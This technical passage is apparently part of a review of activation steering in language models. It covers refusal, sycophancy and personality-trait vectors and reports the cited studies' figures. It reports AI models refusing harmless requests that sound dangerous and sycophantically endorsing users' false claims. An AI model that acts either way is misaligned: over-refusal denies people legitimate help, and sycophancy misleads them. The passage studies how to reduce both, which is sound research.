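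| Vector removed | Compliance with harmful requests | Compliance with pseudo-harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| Plain false-refusal vector | 46.1% | 100% |
| Orthogonalised false-refusal vector | 3.1% | 65.6% |

The plain vector ended false refusal on this test, but it also made the model comply with nearly half of the harmful requests. The orthogonalised vector achieved about 60% of the plain vector's improvement on pseudo-harmful requests, with about 2% of the added harmful compliance. All six percentages are consistent with a test of 128 prompts, in which case the rise in harmful compliance from 2.3% to 3.1% would be a single reply.

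These figures for harmful requests come from string matching, which looks for typical refusal phrases in the reply. This method can miscount because a model may refuse in unusual words, or apologise and then help anyway. Wang and colleagues ran a second evaluation with WildGuard, a model that classifies replies, and found 5.4% harmful compliance when using the orthogonalised vector.

In Llama-3-8B, compliance with harmful requests rose from 3.1% to 6.1%, so the separation was less clean there. Wang and colleagues put the losses in general ability below one percentage point, although Llama-3-8B lost 1.1 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

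### Why some false refusals remain

A simple model of the two vectors helps to explain these results. Harmful requests usually sound dangerous too. Let s be the shift in the activations that comes from dangerous wording, and h the further shift that comes from actual harm. Then, roughly,

w = s and r = s + h.

Removing w therefore also removes the signal of dangerous wording from harmful requests. The jump to 46.1% suggests that the model relies on this signal when it refuses correctly, or that s and h overlap so much that removing one weakens the other.

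Suppose that s and h are perpendicular and equally long. Orthogonalising w against r then gives

w′ = s − (s + h)/2 = (s − h)/2.

After this direction is removed, the average harmful request still differs from the average harmless one by s + h. The average pseudo-harmful request, which used to differ by s, now differs by (s + h)/2, so the later layers receive an activation halfway between the harmless and harmful averages. Some pseudo-harmful requests will be close enough to the harmful average for the model to keep refusing them, which may be why about a third of pseudo-harmful requests still failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

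The calculation also shows that the edit preserves every activation's component along r, whether or not the request is harmful. If refusal depended only on that component, removing w′ could not have reduced false refusals. The later layers must therefore also respond to a part of the false-refusal vector that lies outside r, which makes the separation possible.

One could instead subtract the pseudo-harmful mean from the harmful mean. Under the same model, the dangerous wording cancels and the difference is h alone. Orthogonalising w against h would protect the signal of actual harm from removal, but not the signal of dangerous wording. If correct refusals also depend on the wording, as the result for the plain vector suggests, this method would protect them less well.

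### Partial orthogonalisation

Some requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. A question about how to kill a fish might come from an angler or from someone who enjoys hurting animals, and the text alone may not show which. Developers can reasonably disagree about whether a model should answer. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract only part of the overlap:

w_λ = w − λ(w·r̂)r̂,

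where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. At λ = 0 this is the plain vector, and at λ = 1 it is the fully orthogonalised one. In between, the vector keeps a share 1 − λ of its component along r. A lower λ makes the model answer more of the ambiguous requests, at the risk of answering harmful ones too, so the best value depends on how cautious the developer wants the model to be.

The effect of λ is not proportional. For example, suppose w and r have a cosine of 0.8 and an activation points along r. Removing the plain vector w deletes 64% of the activation's component along r. At λ = 0.5, the vector's cosine with r is still about 0.55, and removing it deletes 31%. At λ = 1, removing the vector deletes none of that component. How these percentages affect refusals depends on the model, so one has to choose λ by testing replies to harmful, pseudo-harmful and ambiguous requests.

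A single λ also applies to every request, so changing it can make the model more or less cautious overall but can't separate the angler's request from the other person's.

### Results on newer models

Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2025) ran the method on five models to compare it with their own method in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*. The pseudo-harmful prompts came from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that models often refuse. The table gives the percentage of requests each model complied with before and after the removal.

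| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | OR-Bench-Hard, before | OR-Bench-Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.6 | 5.5 | 14.8 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7 | 14.6 | 57.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 61.5 | 62.9 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.3 | 30.1 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1 | 25.1 | 81.1 | 82.6 |

The gain on Llama-2-7B-Chat matches the original result, but that model had unusually large room to improve because it initially refused about 85% of the harmless prompts. The Qwen3 models gained at most 2.6 points. The edit did more harm than good in Qwen3-14B, where harmful compliance rose by 5.0 points and harmless compliance by only 1.5. Qwen3-1.7B had almost no false refusals to remove, but Qwen3-8B refused a quarter of the harmless prompts and the vector barely helped.

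Jiang and colleagues also found a larger loss of ability than the original tests showed. Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 14.6% to 9.4%, although its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by only 0.6 points. The other models lost between 0.6 and 1.6 points on MATH.

In *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, another group, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tested the method on models they had safety-trained themselves. In Qwen2.5-7B, compliance with OR-Bench prompts rose from 34% to 71%, while the rate at which the model resisted harmful requests fell only from 95% to 93%. In Llama-3-8B, however, compliance with OR-Bench prompts fell from 59% to 53%. These results do not isolate the effect of orthogonalisation, because the group also added the true-refusal vector and only partly removed the false-refusal vector.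 For Llama-3-8B, the strengths were 0.5 for the addition and 0.3 for the removal, and the addition may have cancelled the benefit.

### One vector for many kinds of false refusal

The method assumes that one vector can represent false refusal in general. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, give reasons to doubt this. They gave Llama-3.1-8B legitimate tasks that involve sensitive text, such as translating into French a question about making chlorine gas. Their false-refusal vector is the mean activation on harmless prompts that the model refused minus the mean on harmless prompts that it answered. Wang, Hu and colleagues had instead grouped prompts by how they sound.

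The false-refusal vector had a cosine of 0.41 with the true-refusal vector at layer 17. The two overlap substantially, but most of the false-refusal vector lies outside the true-refusal direction. The false-refusal vectors also differed between tasks. Activations in the middle layers grouped mainly by task, and refused prompts lay close to answered prompts from the same task. A vector averaged over several tasks may therefore fit none of them well.

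The evidence for this is fairly limited. All 48 false refusals in the main dataset came from two of the five tasks, sentiment analysis and translation, because the model refused too few harmless prompts in the other three. Maskey and colleagues later extended the data to twelve tasks and again found that refusal directions depended on the task.

They also measured the overlap's effect in the opposite direction by removing the true-refusal vector and counting both kinds of refusal. False refusals fell from 55% to 25%, and true refusals from 65% to 20%. At a cosine of 0.41, removing one vector leaves the other with 91% of its length, so the drop in false refusals is much larger than the geometry alone would suggest. One possible reason is that many prompts lie close to the point where the model switches from refusing to answering, so a small shift changes many replies.

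Steering adapted to each task improved the trade-off. It eliminated the false refusals but still reduced true refusals from 65% to 30%. Maskey and colleagues did not orthogonalise these task-specific vectors against true refusal, and doing so would be a natural next test.

The side effect can also occur in models that take audio as input. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of false refusal in these models, plain activation steering reduced false refusals but could also reduce true ones.

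### ALTSTEER: refusing and offering an alternative

Orthogonalising against refusal can also help change how a model refuses. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) wanted models to turn down a harmful request and then explain the danger or suggest something safe. Llama-3.1-8B usually gave only a short refusal. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, just 12.9% of its replies both refused and offered an alternative.

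They built their refusal vector by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. Since both groups are harmful, much of what represents harmful content cancels, and the vector is closer to refusal itself than Wang, Hu and colleagues' r. For the alternative vector, they ran harmful requests that the model refuses with each of two instructions. One was to give a short refusal, a reason and a safe alternative, and the other was to refuse in one sentence and add nothing more. The vector is the difference between the two instructions' mean activations at the last token before the reply.

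Both instructions ask for a refusal, so most of the refusal component should cancel, but some may remain if one instruction prompts a firmer refusal than the other. Kwon and colleagues therefore orthogonalise the alternative vector against the refusal vector. They add both vectors while the model writes, and change their strengths from token to token. With i the number of the token and T = 512 the maximum length, the strengths for Llama-3.1-8B are

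refusal: 1.5 × (1 − √(i/T))

alternative: 1.0 × (1 + √(i/T)).

The refusal vector is stronger at first, the two vectors are equally strong after about 20 tokens, and by the end only the alternative vector is left. To avoid disturbing ordinary conversations, the method steers only if the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and the refusal vectors, averaged across all layers, is positive.

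On AdvBench, the share of replies that refused and offered an alternative rose from 12.9% to 79.0%. Some alternatives contained harmful information, so Kwon and colleagues also counted the replies with a safe alternative. Across four sets of harmful requests, the share of these replies rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, but the share of alternatives that leaked harmful information also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Qwen2.5-7B already offered safe alternatives in 84.3% of its replies, and this fell to 83.1% with the method. Compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous didn't change in Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 96.8% to 95.2% in Qwen2.5-7B.

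To find out what each vector contributes, they steered Llama-3.1-8B with one at a time:

| Vectors added | Replies with an alternative | Alternatives that leaked harmful information | Replies with a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 24.4% | 5.5% | 23.0% |
| Alternative only | 66.6% | 24.9% | 50.0% |
| Both | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |

The alternative vector produces most of the effect, and the refusal vector makes the alternatives safer. In one example, the alternative vector alone led the model to decline a request for a hacking script and then offer a toy version of the attack. With both vectors, the model offered advice on testing systems and reporting flaws.

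This comparison doesn't show whether orthogonalisation helped, because Kwon and colleagues never steered with the original alternative vector. There is also a mathematical reason to expect a limited effect when both vectors are in use. Let a be the original alternative vector, a′ the orthogonalised one and r now the refusal vector, so that a = a′ + cr for some number c. Adding r with strength p and a with strength q gives

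pr + qa = (p + cq)r + qa′.

Using the original vector is thus the same as using the orthogonalised one with a different strength of refusal. Orthogonalisation changes the timing of refusal. If c is positive, the original vector adds more refusal as its strength grows, just when the schedule is meant to phase refusal out. A different schedule for the refusal vector could correct this without orthogonalisation.

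If c is positive, orthogonalising has removed some refusal from the alternative vector. When that vector is used alone, no refusal vector makes up for the loss, and this may have contributed to the 24.9% leakage. Steering with a alone would test this directly.

The alternative vector also depends on the wording of the two instructions. With vectors from three differently worded pairs, the model both refused and offered an alternative in 92%, 91% and 80% of its replies to another set of harmful requests, compared with 16% without steering. The vector seems to capture more than one phrasing, but the third pair isolated the behaviour less well.

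## Sycophantic and honest agreement: separating by balanced data

When a model endorses a user's false claim, its reply can look the same as honest agreement with a true one. Researchers usually build a sycophancy vector by comparing replies that give in to a mistaken user with replies that correct the user. Only the first group agrees with the user, so the vector also encodes agreement in general. Subtracting it can therefore make a model contradict users who are right. Researchers could orthogonalise the vector after building it, as they did for refusal, or balance the data so that agreement no longer correlates with error.

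### A vector that lowers both kinds of agreement

Tests of sycophancy vectors often miss this side effect because they include only users who are wrong. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested both sides of 25 topics. Some topics had a correct side ("The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round"), while others were matters of taste ("Cats are better than dogs" and the reverse). Buchan gave Llama-3-8B one statement at a time as the user's view, prompted it to answer yes or no as a friend in a casual conversation, and collected 20 answers per statement. The vector was the mean layer-8 activation before disagreeing answers minus the mean before agreeing answers.

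On seven topics, nearly all of them matters of taste, the unsteered model agreed with both of the contradictory statements more than 60% of the time. Its average agreement on these topics was 93%, and adding the vector at a strength of 2 reduced it by 89%. Agreement with correct statements of established fact started at a similar level, 96%, and fell by 14%. Across all the established facts, including those the model had endorsed less often, it fell by 20%. The steered model was less likely to agree that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real.

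The vector lowers agreement in general, but it lowers sycophantic agreement much more easily. Buchan argues that the similar starting levels rule out the simple explanation that sycophantic agreement had further to fall. However, a rate close to 100% doesn't show how strongly the model favours an answer. Twenty samples can't distinguish a 97% chance of "yes" from a 99.99% chance, and the second would take a much stronger intervention to reverse.

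Replacing the casual prompt with a neutral one also reduced sycophantic agreement, from 93% to 5% without any steering. Under the neutral prompt, applying the vector at a strength of 1 reduced honest agreement with correct statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of only 3% under the casual prompt.

Buchan also compared the model's activations for the two kinds of agreement. They varied in different subspaces, which had an overlap of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. The steering vector nevertheless had almost equal components in the two subspaces. But most of the sycophantic answers were about tastes and the honest ones were about science and history, so the subspaces may differ because of the subject matter. Ruling this out requires examples of both kinds of agreement on the same topics.

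### Varying agreement and correctness independently

A balanced design has two factors: whether the model agrees, and whether the user is right. Let s be +1 if the model agrees and −1 if it disagrees, and let c be +1 if the user is right and −1 if the user is wrong. The product sc is then +1 when the model's reply is true, because a true reply either agrees with a user who is right or corrects one who is wrong. A simple model of the activation is

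μ + s·a + c·u + sc·t,

where μ is the overall mean, a is the direction for agreement, u the direction for the user being right, and t the direction for the reply being true. Leaving out μ, the four combinations have these means:

| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | a + u + t (honest agreement) | a − u − t (sycophantic agreement) |
| Model disagrees | −a + u − t (mistaken disagreement) | −a − u + t (honest correction) |

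The usual sycophancy vector is sycophantic agreement minus honest correction, or 2a − 2t, and uses only the right-hand column. Subtracting it pushes the model towards both disagreement and truth. Both pushes favour correcting the user when the user is wrong, but they conflict when the user is right, and the model will then contradict the user if the push towards disagreement is stronger.

The left-hand column gives a second difference between agreeing and disagreeing, 2a + 2t. Averaging the two columns' differences cancels t and leaves 2a, just as averaging over affirmative and negated statements isolated the general truth direction. Averaging the two rows' differences between right and wrong users gives 2u. The four means should have equal weight in these averages, even if some combinations have more examples.

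*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) derives the same formulas for two other factors, whether a model's answer is correct and whether the model judges it correct. The balanced averages also cancel any interaction between the factors.

For sycophancy, the interaction is the useful part. Half the difference between the two columns' vectors is 2t, which favours agreement when the user is right and correction when the user is wrong. Steering along t could therefore reduce sycophancy without making the model contrarian, provided that the later layers use this direction to choose a reply. The balanced data give t whatever the angle between a and t, whereas orthogonalising 2a − 2t against a gives a multiple of t only if a and t are perpendicular.

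The data must include all four combinations. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes what can happen when some are missing from training data. It reports on a model trained on greatest common divisor problems in which the user offered a correct answer and the model confirmed it. These examples fit two rules equally well, confirming whatever the user says and giving the right answer. After training, the model confirmed wrong answers too.

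Conversations in which the user pushes back require the same care. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) counts a change of answer as sycophantic only if the model switches from a correct answer to an incorrect one, since the opposite change is a desirable correction. Answer letters can distort a test as well as a vector. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), 200 of the 300 test questions offered "Agree" as option A and "Disagree" as option B. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the options reversed and measured the shift between the letters separately.

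### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test with all four combinations. It used nine datasets, one of arithmetic problems and eight of factual statements about topics such as cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In each example, the user made a true or false claim, and the reply either repeated it or gave a different answer. The researchers wrote the replies themselves, so they could include ones that disagreed with a true claim, which models rarely produce.

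They kept only items the model reliably answered correctly, so that agreement due to a lack of knowledge would not be counted as sycophancy. The model had to give the correct answer in at least 80% of 50 samples and assign it at least 2.7 times the probability of the next best answer.

Praise was a third factor. In half the design, the reply included flattery such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user was right. Other replies contained similar but neutral remarks, such as "That's a passable question", so that the praise vector would not merely encode whether the reply commented on the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not try to separate deserved from undeserved praise. Their users introduced themselves as mathematics professors, so any praise for subtracting 12 from 18 was excessive.

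For each behaviour, they computed a difference vector at the last token of the reply, comparing replies that showed the behaviour with all the others. They scored activations by their dot product with the vector and used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated the two groups. AUROC is the probability that a random reply with the behaviour scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

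In Qwen3-30B, the score for telling sycophantic from genuine agreement was about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15, and above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. In the early layers of Llama-3.3-70B, the vectors almost never misclassified agreement as disagreement, but they classified 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine. In the late layers, that share fell to 7%.

### How the angle changes with depth

A vector from one dataset may contain features specific to its topic, such as arithmetic or cities. To find what the datasets share, Vennemeyer and colleagues scaled each behaviour's nine vectors to the same length, stacked them as the rows of a matrix, and applied singular value decomposition. The first axis this produces accounts for as much of the nine vectors as a single direction can. The researchers then compared the first axes of different behaviours at each layer.

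In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the axes for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly parallel, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to separate around layer 10, and by layer 25 the cosine was about 0.07. From layer 30 they partly realigned. The axis for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines below 0.2 at every layer. The other four models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

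The four-part table helps to interpret the falling cosine. If the combinations are equally common, sycophantic agreement minus the average of the other three is proportional to a − (u + t), and the vector for genuine agreement is proportional to a + (u + t). Their dot product is proportional to |a|² − |u + t|². A cosine of 0.99 means that agreement dominates both vectors, and a cosine near zero means that a and u + t are about equally long. If a and u + t are perpendicular, the fall in the cosine corresponds to u + t growing from 7% to 93% of the length of a.

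So the model may still represent agreement in general at layer 25, but with an equally large added signal about whether the user and the reply are right. Both difference vectors would then still contain a, even though they are perpendicular.

### Steering and removal tests

Vennemeyer and colleagues next added each vector to the activations, one layer at a time, and measured how often the model showed each behaviour. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points, for the steered behaviour and for whichever of the other two changed more.

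| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest cross-effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
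| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The cross-effects are small, but they are weaker evidence than they seem that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Because of the filter for known answers, the unsteered model agreed with every user who was right and almost none who were wrong, so steering could only raise sycophantic agreement and only lower genuine agreement. A vector for agreement in general would have passed the same test. Adding it would raise only sycophantic agreement, because genuine agreement was already at its maximum, and subtracting it would lower only genuine agreement, because sycophantic agreement was already near its minimum.

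The removal tests show that the vectors are not identical. After the researchers projected the sycophantic-agreement subspace out of the activations, the score for that behaviour fell to between 0.44 and 0.55, no better than guessing, but genuine agreement and praise remained detectable in the later layers. In a second test, they removed the other two behaviours' subspaces before steering, and the target behaviour still responded selectively. But if a − (u + t) is already perpendicular to a + (u + t), this step removes almost nothing, and the remaining vector still contains agreement.

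Better evidence comes from questions about popular misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport. On these, the unsteered Qwen3-30B sycophantically agreed in 49.8% of its replies and genuinely agreed in 6.2%, so both rates could move in either direction. The changes are again in percentage points:

| Vector | Direction | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | Subtracted | −4.5 | −0.2 |
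| Sycophantic agreement | Added | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Genuine agreement | Subtracted | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Genuine agreement | Added | +0.9 | +2.9 |

Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement vector removed 9% of the sycophantic agreement and 3% of the genuine agreement. Subtracting the genuine-agreement vector reduced genuine agreement more than sycophantic agreement. These opposite patterns would be hard to explain if both vectors represented agreement in general. The two kinds of agreement therefore appear to be separable, although the effects are small even with a steering coefficient of 32.

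The separation was less clear in longer conversations. Steering with the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement vector. But the two vectors increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

Buchan's vector may have been less selective because it was applied at layer 8 of a Llama model, and in early layers sycophantic and honest agreement have nearly the same difference vector. The vector also came from contrasting agreement with disagreement, without separating users who were right from users who were wrong.

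Buchan raises another possible explanation, which is that individual attention heads carry the distinction and it becomes diluted when the model adds their outputs to the residual stream. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They traced how a user's stated opinion influences the answer and disabled the heads responsible, which substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. A different set of heads responded to pushback without any content, such as "Are you sure?", so even one kind of sycophantic agreement can depend on more than one mechanism.

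### Facts, opinions and three modes of sycophancy

Whether two forms of sycophancy share a direction can also depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on a fact with giving in on an opinion. In each conversation, the user made a claim, the assistant disagreed, and the user replied with a phrase such as "No, that's not right." The researchers recorded whether the model then changed its position. For each form and model, the final dataset contained 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic replies, balanced for average length.

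The cosine similarity between the factual and opinion vectors was 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering with one vector also affected the other type of sycophancy more in Gemma than in Llama. In Gemma, the opinion vector changed the rate of factual sycophancy by up to 64 percentage points, almost as much as the factual vector's 68. In Llama, the factual vector changed opinion sycophancy by only 19 points, compared with 59 for the opinion vector.

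For Llama, Baez and colleagues compared one vector from mixed data with two separate vectors whose strengths they could tune independently. The lowest rate of factual sycophancy without too many unusable replies was 11% with the mixed vector and 9% with the separate ones. For opinion sycophancy, the rates were 14% and 7%. Tuning two strengths instead of one almost guarantees some improvement, so the small factual gain is weak evidence against the single vector, but the halving for opinions suggests that the single vector was a poor compromise.

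The factual conversations never included a user who was right to push back. They cover only the right-hand column of the balanced design, so these vectors probably contain agreement as well. A model steered with them might give in less often to false claims but also refuse to correct its own mistakes. Wording is another possible confound, because a classifier that used only the words of the replies scored between 0.84 and 0.97 at detecting sycophancy.

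Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by its apparent motive instead. They presented 948 situations involving social pressure to Gemma-2-9B, each with a neutral instruction and with three personas. One persona agreed out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. For each situation, they subtracted the neutral activation from the persona activations to cancel the situation's content.

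The leading dimensions of the three resulting sets of differences were nearly parallel. The modes differed in dimensions with less variance. This explains how one sycophancy vector can affect all three modes without separating them. It also suggests that orthogonalising one mode against another would leave only a short, noisy vector.

A linear classifier identified the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards, whereas a language model that read only the replies identified the condition correctly in 57.8% of cases. The classifier may have relied partly on differences between the personas' instructions, so Jain and colleagues also used situations that encouraged each mode without a persona. The classifier still reached 96.7% at layer 18, but it could have used differences in the situations' text. The researchers did not steer the model from one mode to another, so it remains unclear whether the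 smaller dimensions can control the modes separately.

### Ready-made persona vectors

Instead of balancing the sycophancy data, one can use a vector made without it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used vectors that other researchers had made by comparing a model in a role, such as a sceptic or a judge, with the same model as its usual assistant. Kelkar and colleagues did use some sycophancy data to choose the steering strengths. For comparison, they also built a CAA vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

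The main test contained 300 philosophical questions on which the user stated an opinion. Each question appeared with its two options in both orders, because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time. The table shows how steering changed the log-probability of the user's answer relative to the other answer, and by how many percentage points it changed the share of sycophantic choices. Without steering, this share was 59.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 84% for Qwen 3 32B.

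| Vector | Gemma, log-probability | Gemma, choices | Qwen, log-probability | Qwen, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three roles had 68% of the CAA vector's effect on log-probability in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. When choices were counted instead, the roles slightly outperformed CAA in Gemma but had only about 62% of its effect in Qwen. Random vectors also reduced sycophancy in Qwen, by widely varying amounts, so some of the effect there may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

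The role vectors' cosine similarities with the CAA vector were all below 0.17 in absolute value. Nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore have similar effects on sycophancy. This does not show that they work through different mechanisms, since later layers may combine them.

Kelkar and colleagues used eight true and eight false factual claims to test whether a steered Qwen model contradicts users who are right, which can't be tested with philosophical opinions. With either the Skeptic or the Judge vector, the model gave the correct fact all 16 times. The workshop abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate* presented this as an advantage over CAA, but the current paper withdraws that comparison. The original keyword scoring had, for example, counted a reply agreeing that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. When an AI reviewer reread the replies, CAA also scored 16 out of 16. Devil's Advocate scored 13, with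 three replies unclear.

Neither kind of vector visibly reduced accuracy, but eight true claims are too few to rule out a reduction. If a vector made the model reject each true claim with a probability of 14%, the model would still accept all eight about 30% of the time.

### Warmth without sycophancy

Separating warmth from sycophancy is harder than separating praise from agreement. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that, like a good therapist, would be warm towards users without endorsing their mistakes. They combined a sycophancy vector from existing multiple-choice questions with a warmth vector from new data.

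For the new data, language models wrote replies to 1,000 prompts at five levels of warmth, from very cold to very warm. The facts, the advice and the degree of agreement were meant to stay the same at every level. In 503 cases the correct reply contradicted the user's belief, and an AI reviewer found no reply that endorsed the false belief. The warmth vector came from comparing the very warm replies with the very cold ones. It may partly encode length, since the very warm reply was longer in 79.5% of cases.

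The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, original vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised, adding | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised, setting values | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy more than halved warmth, but increasing warmth hardly changed sycophancy. Orthogonalisation recovered 12 or 13 points of the lost warmth. Even so, the model ended up less warm than without steering, despite being steered towards warmth.

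Ogasawara and colleagues use "orthogonalise" for a change of coordinates. They write the part of an activation that lies in the plane of the warmth and sycophancy vectors as a weighted sum of the two, and treat the weights as perpendicular axes. Changing one weight doesn't change the other, but when they convert the result back, adding a given amount to the warmth weight is the same as adding that multiple of the original warmth vector. The change of coordinates alone therefore can't be why addition gave 42.0 in the new coordinates and 30.0 in the old ones, so the step sizes or some other detail of the procedure must have differed. Setting both weights to chosen values is a different operation, because the size of the change then depends on the activation.

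Ogasawara and colleagues also plotted the training activations by warmth and sycophancy. Before orthogonalisation, all the groups lay along one diagonal. Afterwards the groups were easier to tell apart, but the quadrant for warm, non-sycophantic activations remained almost empty. This is surprising, because the warm replies never endorsed a false belief. The researchers suggest that some texts contain elements of both traits despite their design.

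Another explanation is that the quadrant for warm, honest replies may be empty because the data lack some combinations of warmth and sycophancy. The warmth data contain warm and cold replies that are not sycophantic, but no sycophantic replies at matching levels of warmth. The sycophancy vector comes from separate questions, in which nobody controlled warmth. If the sycophantic answers to those questions were also friendlier, the vector includes a warmth component and will place a warm, honest reply on its sycophantic side. The quadrant could then be empty even though such replies exist. It could also be empty because the model represents warmth and sycophancy in similar ways.

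A change of coordinates can't distinguish these explanations, because it only redescribes the activations the researchers already have. They would need warm and cold versions of sycophantic replies to the same 503 prompts. With all four combinations, they could average the sycophancy difference over both levels of warmth and check whether the warm, honest replies still fall on the sycophantic side.

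## Five personality traits: orthogonal vectors that still interfere

Psychologists often describe personality with five traits, known as the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). A developer might want a model to be more outgoing without also becoming more agreeable. With five trait vectors, each trait is a confound for the other four, so researchers have to orthogonalise the whole set instead of a single pair. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim compared several ways of doing this in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026). Even when they made the vectors perpendicular, steering one trait still changed the others.

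### Building the trait vectors

The vectors come from a method that Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) developed in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*. For each trait, they ran a model on 5,000 texts showing a high level of the trait and 5,000 showing a low level. At each layer, they computed the difference vector and scaled it to length 1. They then averaged the vectors across layers to get one vector per trait, giving more weight to layers that separated high from low texts well.

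The resulting vectors overlap considerably. The cosine is 0.68 between openness and extraversion, and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism. Only conscientiousness and extraversion are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.04.

Bhandari and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B interview questions based on the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, once with such a trait vector added and once with it subtracted. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. The effect on a trait is its average rating with the vector added minus its average rating with the vector subtracted, so the largest possible effect is 4.

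### Six treatments of the same vectors

The first treatment leaves the vectors unchanged. *Gram–Schmidt* goes through them in order, subtracting from each vector its components along the earlier results and scaling what remains to length 1. The outcome depends on the order, because any component two vectors share stays in the earlier one and is removed from the later one.

*Selective projection* removes a component only when the cosine between two vectors is above 0.5 in absolute value. *Partial projection* uses the same threshold but removes only half of the component.

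*Symmetric orthonormalisation*, named after the quantum chemist Per-Olov Löwdin, changes all the vectors at once. Let the rows of a matrix D be the trait vectors, and let G = DDᵀ, which contains the dot product of every pair. The new vectors are the rows of

D′ = G^(−1/2) D.

The matrix of their dot products is G^(−1/2) G G^(−1/2) = I, so they all have length 1 and are perpendicular. The order of the traits doesn't affect the result. Of all sets of perpendicular unit vectors, this one has the smallest total squared distance from the original vectors.

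*Soft whitening* replaces G in this formula with (1 − γ)G + γI. At γ = 0 it is the same as symmetric orthonormalisation, and at γ = 1 it leaves the trait vectors unchanged. This method whitens the set of trait vectors, whereas LEACE, described earlier, whitens the activations.

The directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) from the worked example show how the methods differ, with every result scaled to length 1:

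| Treatment | New a | New b | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 |
| Gram–Schmidt, a first | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Gram–Schmidt, b first | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| Partial projection of b | (1, 0) | (0.35, 0.94) | 0.35 |
| Soft whitening, γ = 0.5 | (0.99, −0.13) | (0.49, 0.87) | 0.37 |
| Symmetric | (0.95, −0.32) | (0.32, 0.95) | 0 |

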